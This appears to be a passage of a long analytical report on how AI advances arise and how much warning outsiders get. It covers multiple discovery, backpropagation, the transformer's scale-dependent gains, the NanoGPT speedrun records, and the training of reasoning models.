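When more groups search, the first discovery comes sooner and the leader has a shorter head start. One group's decision not to search also causes less delay. With five equal groups, it delays the first discovery by about five weeks. The first group to make the discovery can gain more time by keeping it secret, since a second group takes about six months on average to make it too. But secrecy also removes a sign that outsiders could have noticed, so they may have less warning even though the method spreads later.

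The result changes if one group is much stronger than the others. If one group has a rate of 2 a year and the other four have 0.125 each, the combined rate is still 2.5, and the first discovery still takes 0.4 years on average. But the strong group makes the discovery first 80% of the time, and when it does, its average head start is two years. If it never searched, the first discovery would take two years on average. Restraint by a dominant laboratory could therefore delay the discovery by a useful amount, unlike the very small delay from restraint by one of several equals.

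Patent disputes give a rough check on these figures. In a study that *Progression of the Inevitable* cites, both sides could show a working model within six months of each other in 45% of near-simultaneous cases, and within a year in 70%. These gaps are shorter than usual because inventors who are many years apart seldom have such disputes.

### Backpropagation

Several people independently invented backpropagation, the method that trains nearly every modern neural network. After the network makes a prediction, the method works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. One backward pass does this for every parameter. Otherwise a developer would have to vary the parameters one at a time, which would take far too long with millions of them.

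In the early 1960s Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used a similar calculation to optimize flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general algorithm in a 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos developed it in a 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and applied it to neural networks in a paper published in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described versions for neural networks in 1985. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that a network trained this way could learn useful internal features, and the method became widely known.

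The number of inventors depends on whether the discovery is the calculation, its use in neural networks, or the proof that it worked well there. The earlier versions look more like rediscoveries across separate fields than like a multiple. Merton described how a published result can go unnoticed until somebody rediscovers it. The 1980s cluster better fits the idea that discoveries happen when their ingredients are ready, since interest in neural networks had revived and computers had become cheap enough for experiments.

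The general algorithm existed for 16 years before the *Nature* paper made it popular for neural networks. LeCun and colleagues used it to read handwritten postal codes in 1989, but its largest effects came later because bigger networks needed fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled images. In 2012, decades after backpropagation for neural networks became public, a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

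### What outsiders could have seen

When separate groups discover the same method, this is evidence about when the method becomes available, but its effect can still be abrupt. Several people invented backpropagation in the 1980s, a sign that the idea was ready to be discovered, but this did not indicate when AlexNet would arrive or that the gain would be so large. Several laboratories also released reasoning models within months of each other, and this timing alone does not establish whether those models were a small step or a large one.

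Outsiders may not see the discovery coming either. Six groups derived the four-factor formula in secret, and four of them treated it as mere theory. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them. Such ideas would also give the least warning. They could go undiscovered for decades with hardly anyone looking, and the group that found one might then be alone in having it for years.

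Software may make some discoveries easier to anticipate. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that generated 103 research hypotheses using only papers available before January 2026. Later work contained 40 of them (39%), and the share ranged from 17% to 67% across topics. Counting only matches with a reliable date of first publication lowers the overall figure to 26%. This is decent evidence that a reader of the public literature can guess some of what researchers will try next. However, a match with a later paper does not show whether an idea would change what AI systems can do, which safety staff would need to know.

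## The transformer: known parts whose combined gain grew with scale

A team at Google published the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Its main parts were already public, so it is a good test case for what a careful reader of the literature could have foreseen.

### From recurrence to attention

Before 2017, the best language systems were recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory and carries it forward to the next word. The most successful type was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. At each word, an LSTM computes

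new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new content

where *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current word and the network's previous state. If *f* stays at 0.9, only 12% of an early word's contribution is left after 20 words. Training can push *f* closer to 1 for information that matters later, but the memory has a fixed size however long the text is. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, describe how this compression makes recurrent networks perform poorly on long passages.

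Translation systems had the same problem. One recurrent network, the encoder, squeezed the whole source sentence into a single list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for every source word instead. In a method called attention, their decoder took a weighted average of these lists for each new word of the translation, and the network learned how to set the weights. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Attention raised the English-to-French BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the best version no longer got worse on sentences of 50 words or more.

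The transformer uses this formula for attention:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

The network calculates three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it multiplies that word's query by every word's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It divides each score by √*d*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is the length of the query and key lists. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. The result is the weighted average of the values.

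Take the word "it" in "The dog slept because it was tired", and suppose its query is (1, 1, 1, 1). With invented numbers for three of the other words, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| because | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

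The result is about (6.7, 2.4), so the updated representation of "it" draws mostly on "dog". Dividing by √*d*ₖ offsets the larger scores that longer lists produce. Without this division, the softmax would put almost all the weight on one word, and training would become very slow.

A recurrent network cannot process word 500 until it has finished word 499, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 sequential steps. This wastes most of the power of graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once. With attention, the calculation for one word does not need the result for any other word in the same layer, so the chip can process all the words together. During training, the correct translation is available, so the network can predict all of its words in parallel while a mask hides the later words from each prediction. The network still has to write new text one word at a time. Attention also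 links any two words directly, while a recurrent network has to carry information through every word between them.

The disadvantage is that attention compares every word with every other. For *n* words, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, a layer of attention takes about *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer about *nd*². With *d* = 512, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-word sentence and about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text.

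### Where the parts came from

Bahdanau and colleagues used attention to connect a translation to its source. Self-attention applies the same calculation within a single text, as in the example of "it" and "dog". In January 2016, Cheng and colleagues added self-attention to an LSTM. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 115 to 108 on a standard collection of news text. Their network still read one word at a time.

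Five months later, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) presented a model that used attention without any recurrence. Its task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The basic version ignored word order and matched the 86.3% accuracy of Cheng's network with about a ninth of the parameters. Adding self-attention raised accuracy to 86.8%. The paper described the method as "trivially parallelizable". Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its authors, later proposed the project that became the transformer.

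Two other parts made it possible to train deep stacks of layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a change. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues used this to train networks of up to 152 layers, and they won that year's main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 3.57%. Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep them in a steady range. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, July 2016) introduced the method and showed that it shortened training, including for recurrent networks.

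Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combined these parts. Their encoder and decoder each had six layers of attention and small ordinary networks, with a residual connection and layer normalization around each component. They also added three things of their own:

- They divided the scores by √*d*ₖ.
- They ran several attention calculations side by side in each layer, which they called multi-head attention.
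- They marked each word's position with a pattern of sine and cosine waves, since attention by itself ignores word order.

The transformer counts as a recombination if the test is whether every essential component had a working predecessor. The three additions helped but were not essential. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the translation score by 0.9 points. Replacing the waves with learned position markers, which an earlier translation system had used, made almost no difference. The division by √*d*ₖ is a correction to a known formula, and an older form of attention worked well without it.

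The best argument for calling the transformer a new paradigm is that nobody had translated text with attention alone before. Choosing among three labels, as Parikh's network did, is much easier than writing a sentence. Arthur counts a technology as radically novel if it achieves a known purpose by a new principle, and the transformer might well qualify. But other groups had already removed recurrence from translation by using convolutions, which process small windows of neighbouring words in parallel. An outsider could therefore have known by July 2016 that recurrence was a bottleneck, that attention could work without it, and how to train deep stacks of layers, and the transformer combined these ideas 11 months later.

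### The first results

Vaswani and colleagues compared their system with the best earlier ones on two standard translation tests. An ensemble in this table is a group of separately trained models that together produce one translation.

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Training for German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
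| Recurrent system with mixture of experts, 2017 | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional system, 2017 | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ensemble of convolutional systems, 2017 | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The smaller transformer took 12 hours to train on eight graphics chips. It beat every earlier system on German with 23 times less computation than the convolutional ensemble, but did worse than all the others on French. The larger transformer took three and a half days to train and set records on both tests, although one passage in the paper gives its French score as 41.0.

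It is hard to say if this was a jump, because the answer depends on which earlier record we extend, and both are too short to give a reliable rate of progress. Among single models, the best German score had risen by 1.4 points in the four months to January 2017, and the transformer's gain of 2.4 points in the next five months was almost on that trend. If we include ensembles, the best score had barely moved for eight months, and the transformer's gain equals about 22 years of progress at that rate.

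The 2017 ablations also do not show how much the central idea contributed. Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads and layers, the length of the lists and other settings, and found, for instance, that cutting the layers from six to two lowered the score by 2.1 points. But they did not test an otherwise identical system with recurrence put back in. A controlled comparison at several scales came only years later.

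### How the advantage grew with computation

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. These are tiny by current standards: GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, is about 6,000 times the size of the largest. All the models learned from the same collection of web text, and the researchers tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) separately for each design. They then took the lowest loss that each design reached at each level of computation *C* and fitted the curve

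loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *α* determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as computation rises. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Because the exponents differ, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain depends on where we measure it. If we set the two losses equal and solve for the ratio of computation, the gain grows in proportion to *C* raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, where *C* is the transformer's computation. Every tenfold increase in *C* therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues report these values:

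| Where they compared the two designs | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the minimum | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 2.5 above the minimum | 29 times |
| Computation typical of 2017 | about 77 times |
| Computation typical of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352 times |

The 2017 figure is already beyond the study's largest LSTM runs, and the 2023 figure is about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The last row is also not quite comparable to the first two, because it uses an early style of transformer, with a less efficient balance between model size and data, while they use a modern one.

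To test whether later improvements to the transformer had a similar effect, they also built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components, including the position markers and the normalization. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's 0.093. The later changes somewhat reduced the computation needed for training at every scale, but they hardly affected how fast loss falls as computation grows.

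The other scale-dependent improvement is in how developers divide computation between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on less data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found with its Chinchilla model that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase.

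Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much computation this correction saves. The correction saves practically nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP. Later research traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in the original study. The rule worked well in small experiments but wasted computation when developers applied it to large models.

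These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, with shares measured on a log scale because gains multiply. The switch from LSTMs to transformers alone contributed 72%. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, the product of 352 and 3.7 for these two changes and 2.6 for everything else. The 2.6 combines a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and about 1.3 for the other components, whose combined gain is smaller than their separate effects would suggest.

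### How one early change can look like steady progress

Others had described the same period as one of smooth improvement. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and year of publication. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Besiroglu told MIT CSAIL that the team's preferred explanation was that algorithms had improved at a roughly constant rate while computation grew much faster.

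In that analysis, the transformer is important but not overwhelming. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at 7.2 times, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7, and raised the estimate to 9.6 times in the later conference version. Both versions equate the gain to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The two accounts differ mainly because they use different reference points. Suppose nobody had improved the transformer after 2017, but developers kept using more computation each year. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still have grown. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent transformers gain about 63% a year against LSTMs because training runs are getting larger. After five years, a researcher using the LSTM as the reference would report that algorithms had become 11 times more efficient. A researcher using the 2017 transformer would report no progress, which would better describe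 what inventors had done in that time.

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate each year. Computation also rose nearly every year, so the formula can credit the passage of time with gains that came from running one old idea at a larger scale. Versions in which the exponents changed over time fitted almost as well as the main version, so the historical data are not enough to separate the two explanations with much confidence. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to change once, they found markedly faster progress after the start of 2017 than before, but other cut-off years made little difference. That fits a large change around the time of the transformer, although they did not consider it strong evidence of a speed-up.

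They were also cautious about the total gain. No pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warned that some innovations might bring little benefit in small models.

### How far to trust the large figures

Anson Ho, first author on the smooth estimate, largely accepts that scale-dependence matters. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that many gains that seemed to come from a stream of new algorithms could have come from scaling up a handful of them. But Ho objects to inferring what happens at 10²³ FLOP from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, because the difference between the two slopes might change with scale.

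Calculations by Gundlach and colleagues confirm that the estimated total gain depends heavily on the slopes. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times instead of 3,360. The share from the two scale-dependent changes is more stable and stays above half throughout. So the ranking of the innovations is more reliable than the figure of 352.

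Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. In one of Gundlach's tests, ignoring a standard recommendation to randomly switch off parts of an LSTM during training cut the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers handle long passages better than recurrent networks do, so longer passages might have widened the gap.

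Gundlach and colleagues also tested a short list of innovations, covering activation functions, position markers, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. They relied on other papers for mixture of experts and ran no experiments on training data. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and better data or many small improvements could explain the gap. Ho thinks data explains much of recent progress, partly because models kept improving over a year in which training computation grew little. However, the 22,000-fold estimate may be too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that Ho's method can mistake differences between laboratories for progress over time, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

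Independent evidence supports the direction of the result but not its exact size. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Ho and colleagues cite another estimate that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less computation than a 2014 recurrent system to reach the same translation score. That is close to the 77 times for 2017, though the older system did not yet use attention. However, some earlier studies found that changing a network's design had little effect on its exponent. The transformer's advantage probably grew with scale, but nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check how big it is today.

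### What this means for warning

In 2017, someone who compared a transformer with an LSTM on a very small budget might have found about an eightfold gain. That would have been useful, but not enough to predict that one design would replace all the others. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse than their predecessors in small tests and better in large ones. Small tests can also overstate a method's value. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

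The same dependence on scale slowed the transformer's effect and made it easier to follow. The larger 2017 model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 13,000 times as much three years later. Much of the benefit arrived only as developers paid for bigger training runs, and outsiders could partly observe the chips, electricity and money these required. Safety researchers who knew that the transformer scaled well could have used those three years to study several generations of smaller models.

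That delay occurred because the largest training runs in 2017 were still small. A company that already owns enormous data centers could apply a new scale-dependent method in its next large run and get most of the gain at once. Suppose developers had kept scaling LSTMs until 2023 and only then discovered the transformer. If the 352-fold estimate is right, they would have gained more than five years of progress at Ho's average rate in a single step. The 77-fold gain at 2017 levels equals about four years. Observers would have had no specific warning from spending, because the data centers would already have been running for other reasons.

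Testing a new method at several model sizes would give earlier warning than testing it at one. The difference between 0.093 and 0.067 is visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips. A university group could do the same for any published method, though not for one that a company keeps secret. The results wouldn't be enough to predict whether the eventual gain will be hundreds of times or tens of thousands, but they could identify methods that deserve a larger trial before a developer uses them in a frontier model.

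## The NanoGPT speedrun and ablation studies: what small improvements add up to

The transformer was one large change, but most improvements to AI training are small. Since 2024, a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has recorded dozens of these small improvements in order, with the code for each. Together with ablation studies, this record gives some idea of how much borrowed ideas can improve training, and whether combining them adds anything beyond their separate gains.

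### 77 records in 22 months

Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as they can. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text called FineWeb, and everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 graphics chips. The first contestants started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took 45 minutes to reach that loss. It reproduces the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants can change the network, the training method and the low-level code, but not the text that the model learns from.

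In April 2026 METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March. The time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. (A post on Backlist (2026) puts the record at 77.34 seconds by June, which makes it 35-fold.) METR sorted the records by where the main idea came from:

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
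| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or software library | FlashAttention 3, a faster way to calculate attention | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | A pattern of shortcuts between layers, from an image network | 3.0 times |
| Invented | The core idea began in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 times |

Speedups multiply because each record shortens a time that earlier records already reduced. The product 6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 is about 32, which matches the total speedup of 31 apart from rounding. On a log scale, imported ideas account for a little over half the progress and invented ones for about a seventh.

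METR also rated how hard each idea was to think of. Shallow changes, such as installing a newer version of a library, and moderate ones, which take some expertise, together gave about a 21-fold speedup, out of a total of 31-fold. One switch to a newly released attention library brought a 30% speedup. Because speedups multiply, all the deep ideas and breakthroughs together account for a factor of only about 1.5. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, made with help from an AI coding tool, so the exact split is uncertain.

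Inventions became more common over time, accounting for only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later 57. The early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, and once they had used the obvious techniques, they had to find their own. But the gains shrank. The first 20 records cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3, or roughly 14% per record, while the later ones averaged about 1.3% each.

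The speedrun's overall pace was about 6.5-fold a year. Training efficiency at this scale has improved only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year since 2019, according to two analyses that METR cites. The contest went faster largely because it started from a plain program and could draw on years of published techniques. Those techniques resemble the backlog of untested combinations in Weitzman's model, but the speedrun used a language model far behind the best ones, so its rapid progress did not raise the frontier.

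The list contains only successes, so we cannot tell how often each kind of idea fails. Other projects suggest that most ideas fail. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy had an AI agent run 700 experiments on another small model, and only 20 of them, about 3%, produced improvements. Together, those improvements made training 11% faster on a somewhat larger model. Prime Intellect, a company that had AI agents work on the speedrun, released the logs of about 10,000 runs.

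### Muon, an invention made mostly of known parts

Muon is an optimizer, the rule that decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of the adjustment separately for each parameter. Muon works on a whole matrix (a rectangular grid of parameters) at once. It first averages recent gradients, which are the directions that would reduce the error fastest, into a matrix *G*. Any matrix can be split into

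*G* = *U S V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* describe a set of independent directions and *S* lists how strong each one is. A few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces *G* with approximately *U V*ᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength, so the network also learns from the weak ones.

Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would take too long, so Muon uses a shortcut called a Newton–Schulz iteration. It needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very fast. In its simplest form, each step changes every strength *s* to 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Muon uses a faster and rougher version, which generally leaves strengths between 0.7 and 1.3, according to lucaslingle's blog post *AdamW or Muon?*.

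Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that their optimizer raises sample efficiency by over 30%, so the same result takes at least 23% less training data, and that it adds less than 3% to the running time. It improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35. That is most of the factor of 1.6 that METR credits to inventions, and leaves a factor of about 1.2 for the roughly 19 other inventions combined.

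METR counts Muon as an invention because its core idea began in the speedrun. But gradient averaging and the Newton–Schulz iteration were both old, and an earlier optimizer, Shampoo, already treated each matrix as a unit. If we treat published methods as the parts being combined, Muon is closer to a recombination than to a new paradigm. The factor of 1.6 is therefore better read as an upper limit on what new paradigms contributed to the speedrun.

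Muon also spread well beyond the contest. It first set a record in October 2024, and by July 2025 two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, had been trained with it. So outsiders had about nine months' notice that developers might train large models this way. Muon now comes with PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks.

How much Muon helps at that size is less clear. According to lucaslingle, one 2025 study found that Muon roughly halves the computation needed. A set of reading notes titled *Muon* cites a comparison in which the gain was 1.3 to 1.4 times for models of up to 520 million parameters but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The results may differ partly because researchers tuned AdamW more carefully in some comparisons than in others.

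### Bigram Hash Embedding, a 2017 idea joined to a recent one

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table, which gives it a list of learned numbers called an embedding. A table for bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, could immediately give the model the particular meaning of "New" followed by "York". But the speedrun model has 50,304 possible tokens, which make about 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for a table.

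The contestant ClassicLarry (2026) solved this with hashing in *New Record*. A fixed arithmetic rule turns the two tokens' numbers into one of about 250,000 row numbers. Around 10,000 possible pairs share each row, but few are common in real text, so harmful clashes are rare. The model adds the numbers in the pair's row to its working representation at every layer, and learns how much weight each layer should give them. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, but the larger table increases the amount of data sent between chips.

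The idea came from a 2017 paper on hash embeddings and from discussion of *Engram*, a memory module in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek modernized an older technique. The new record, set in January 2026, cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds. About 5.1 seconds of the reduction came from the new table and half a second from fixing a bug. To check that the gain was not luck, ClassicLarry trained the model six times. The average loss was 3.2776, and a method whose true average was 3.28 would have had about a 0.25% chance of doing that well.

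METR rates this as a deep idea and an invention, though its ingredients were public and had already worked elsewhere. It is a clear example of a recombination nobody had tried, but its gain of 5.6 seconds was modest, equal to about a month of progress at the speedrun's pace over the previous year. Muon's gain was worth less than a month at the faster pace of 2024, so neither was close to a jump.

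The details of a combination can decide whether it works. ClassicLarry tried more elaborate versions with three-token sequences, several hashes and extra controls, but simple addition beat them all. ClassicLarry still warned other contestants that "negative results are close to meaningless" in this kind of work, because a better implementation might succeed. Karpathy (2026) likewise writes in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that ruling out an idea is very difficult or impossible.

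It is also easy to misjudge how much two ideas overlap. The speedrun model already had a smear module, which mixes a little of the previous token into the current one. Another contestant suspected that the bigram table made the module redundant, removed it and saw training get faster. Repeated tests showed that the first result had been a lucky run.

### Whether ideas are worth more together than apart

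Combining many small improvements could produce a jump if some of them helped far more together than separately. Ablation studies can test this, but the result depends on whether researchers add components to an old system or remove them from a new one. The table uses invented efficiencies for two techniques, A and B, with the old system's efficiency set to 1.

| Relationship | A only | B only | Both | Product of gains from adding each alone | Product of gains from removing each alone |
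|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Overlapping | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Dependent on each other | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

Suppose two improvements, A and B, produce a fourfold gain together but no gain alone. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so a researcher who multiplied the two losses would wrongly predict a 16-fold gain from both.

Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as their LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. Nearly all of the gap came from four changes made to the transformer after 2017, which together gave a gain of 1.33 times against a predicted 3.55. The researchers measured those four gains by removing one component at a time from the modern model, so the gap suggests that the components depend on each other, not that ideas are worth less in combination. They compare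 this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across several model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the four changes gave a factor of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The models in these ablations had only 3.6 million parameters. Even if the dependence is real, the total gain from the four changes was small.

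Some techniques clearly suit one system better than another. Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW developed, helps transformers, but the best LSTMs mostly used other optimizers. Karpathy took most of the improvements in his small-model project from the speedrun, but some of the speedrun's techniques did not work there. He also found that settings tuned on a small model did not carry over to a larger one.

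Other evidence suggests that improvements mostly accumulate. AI Productivity reports that all 20 changes from Karpathy's 700 experiments were additive, meaning that they did not cancel each other out. This is partly because the agent kept changes that improved a program already containing the earlier ones. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a leading contestant estimates the time saved by each of 16 ideas from 2025. The estimates add up to 28 seconds, and the record fell by about 35 seconds. The estimates are too rough for the difference to mean much, but there is no sign of a large extra gain from combining the ideas.

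In September 2026, two researchers published a broader test using whole training recipes. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained all 49 combinations. Each run used about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They then fitted the formula

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

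This explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so better data helped old and new recipes by roughly similar amounts. The other 12% includes real interactions and chance, because each combination was trained only once.

Their efficiency estimates also suggest that the gains partly overlap. Better model recipes multiplied efficiency by 1.24 a year, and better data multiplied it by 1.51. Without overlap, the combined gain would be 1.87 times a year, but the measured gain from improving both was 1.57 times. Over six years, that compounds to 15-fold instead of about 43-fold, although part of the difference may come from comparing the gains at different amounts of computation.

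This is reasonable evidence against a large, general bonus from combining data and model improvements, at least in small models. It is much weaker evidence against rare exceptions. Each yearly recipe bundles many techniques, so the experiment cannot detect interactions inside a recipe. Suppose one in a thousand pairs of techniques is extremely valuable when combined. Gundlach and colleagues tested four changes, which make six pairs, so their chance of including such a pair was about 0.6%. A hundred published techniques make 4,950 pairs, and about five would be extremely valuable.

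### Techniques that are worthless until another exists

The speedrun is also biased against finding pairs of changes that help only when combined. An entry has to beat the record, so a contestant who tries one of the changes alone sees no improvement and drops it. The pair will be found only if somebody tries both at once.

Training problems for reinforcement learning are an important example. To reward a model for correct answers, a developer needs a large supply of problems whose answers a computer can check. Building thousands of these problems may do little to improve models until developers use this training method, and the method can't work without the problems. Testing either one alone would make it look useless, but removing either one from the finished system would eliminate the whole gain.

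The speedrun does contain small cases of this kind. Two improvements in 2025 were useful only because Muon already existed: a more accurate replacement for the Newton–Schulz iteration, and faster code for one of Muon's matrix multiplications. The same contestant estimates that each saved about a second, under 1% of the training time. Both refined a method that already worked, so they could be developed with that use in mind.

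The value of an improvement may depend on scale. The researchers who ran the 2019–2025 experiment think that many model improvements mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by preventing instability or memory shortages. Such a technique may look almost worthless in a small model that never has those problems.

Safety staff will probably still get some warning. People rarely spend much effort on something useless, so most components have an earlier purpose. For instance, researchers built collections of math problems to test models before using similar problems to train them. If one half of a pair is public and researchers know what the missing half would have to do, safety staff can watch for it and test rough versions of the combination. They have much less evidence to work with when nobody has thought of the pairing, because the first half then looks like any other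 failed experiment.

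## Reasoning models: a combination that several laboratories reached within months

In 2024 developers greatly scaled up an existing training method that rewards models for solving problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available product of this training, and within six months at least five other companies had released their own reasoning models. These models are a useful case for measuring warning time because most of the ideas they combined were public, the dates are on record, and capability rose faster afterwards.

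### How the training works

Training starts from a pretrained model. The model receives a problem and writes out its working in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words. It then gives a final answer. A checker, often a short program, compares the answer with the known one, or runs tests if the task is to write code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reinforcement learning makes the text of successful attempts more likely.

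Nobody grades the individual steps, so training also strengthens pointless steps in attempts that succeed by luck. But over many thousands of problems, it favors habits such as rechecking a sum or abandoning a failed approach, because these appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

DeepSeek's version of this training is public, so we can follow the arithmetic. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

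advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages.

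If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method also needs a strong base model. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is under 1%, and almost all the computation is wasted. Wei and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP is consistent with this. The need for a strong base model is probably one reason the method didn't take off until 2024, when most of its other parts were at least two years old.

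### Where the parts came from

| Ingredient | Earlier work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing sampled outputs that earn a reward | REINFORCE, by Ronald Williams | 1992 |
| A more stable version for large networks | Proximal policy optimization, from OpenAI | July 2017 |
| Thousands of word problems with known answers | GSM8K, from OpenAI | October 2021 |
| Writing out the steps | Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting, from Google | November 2021 and January 2022 |
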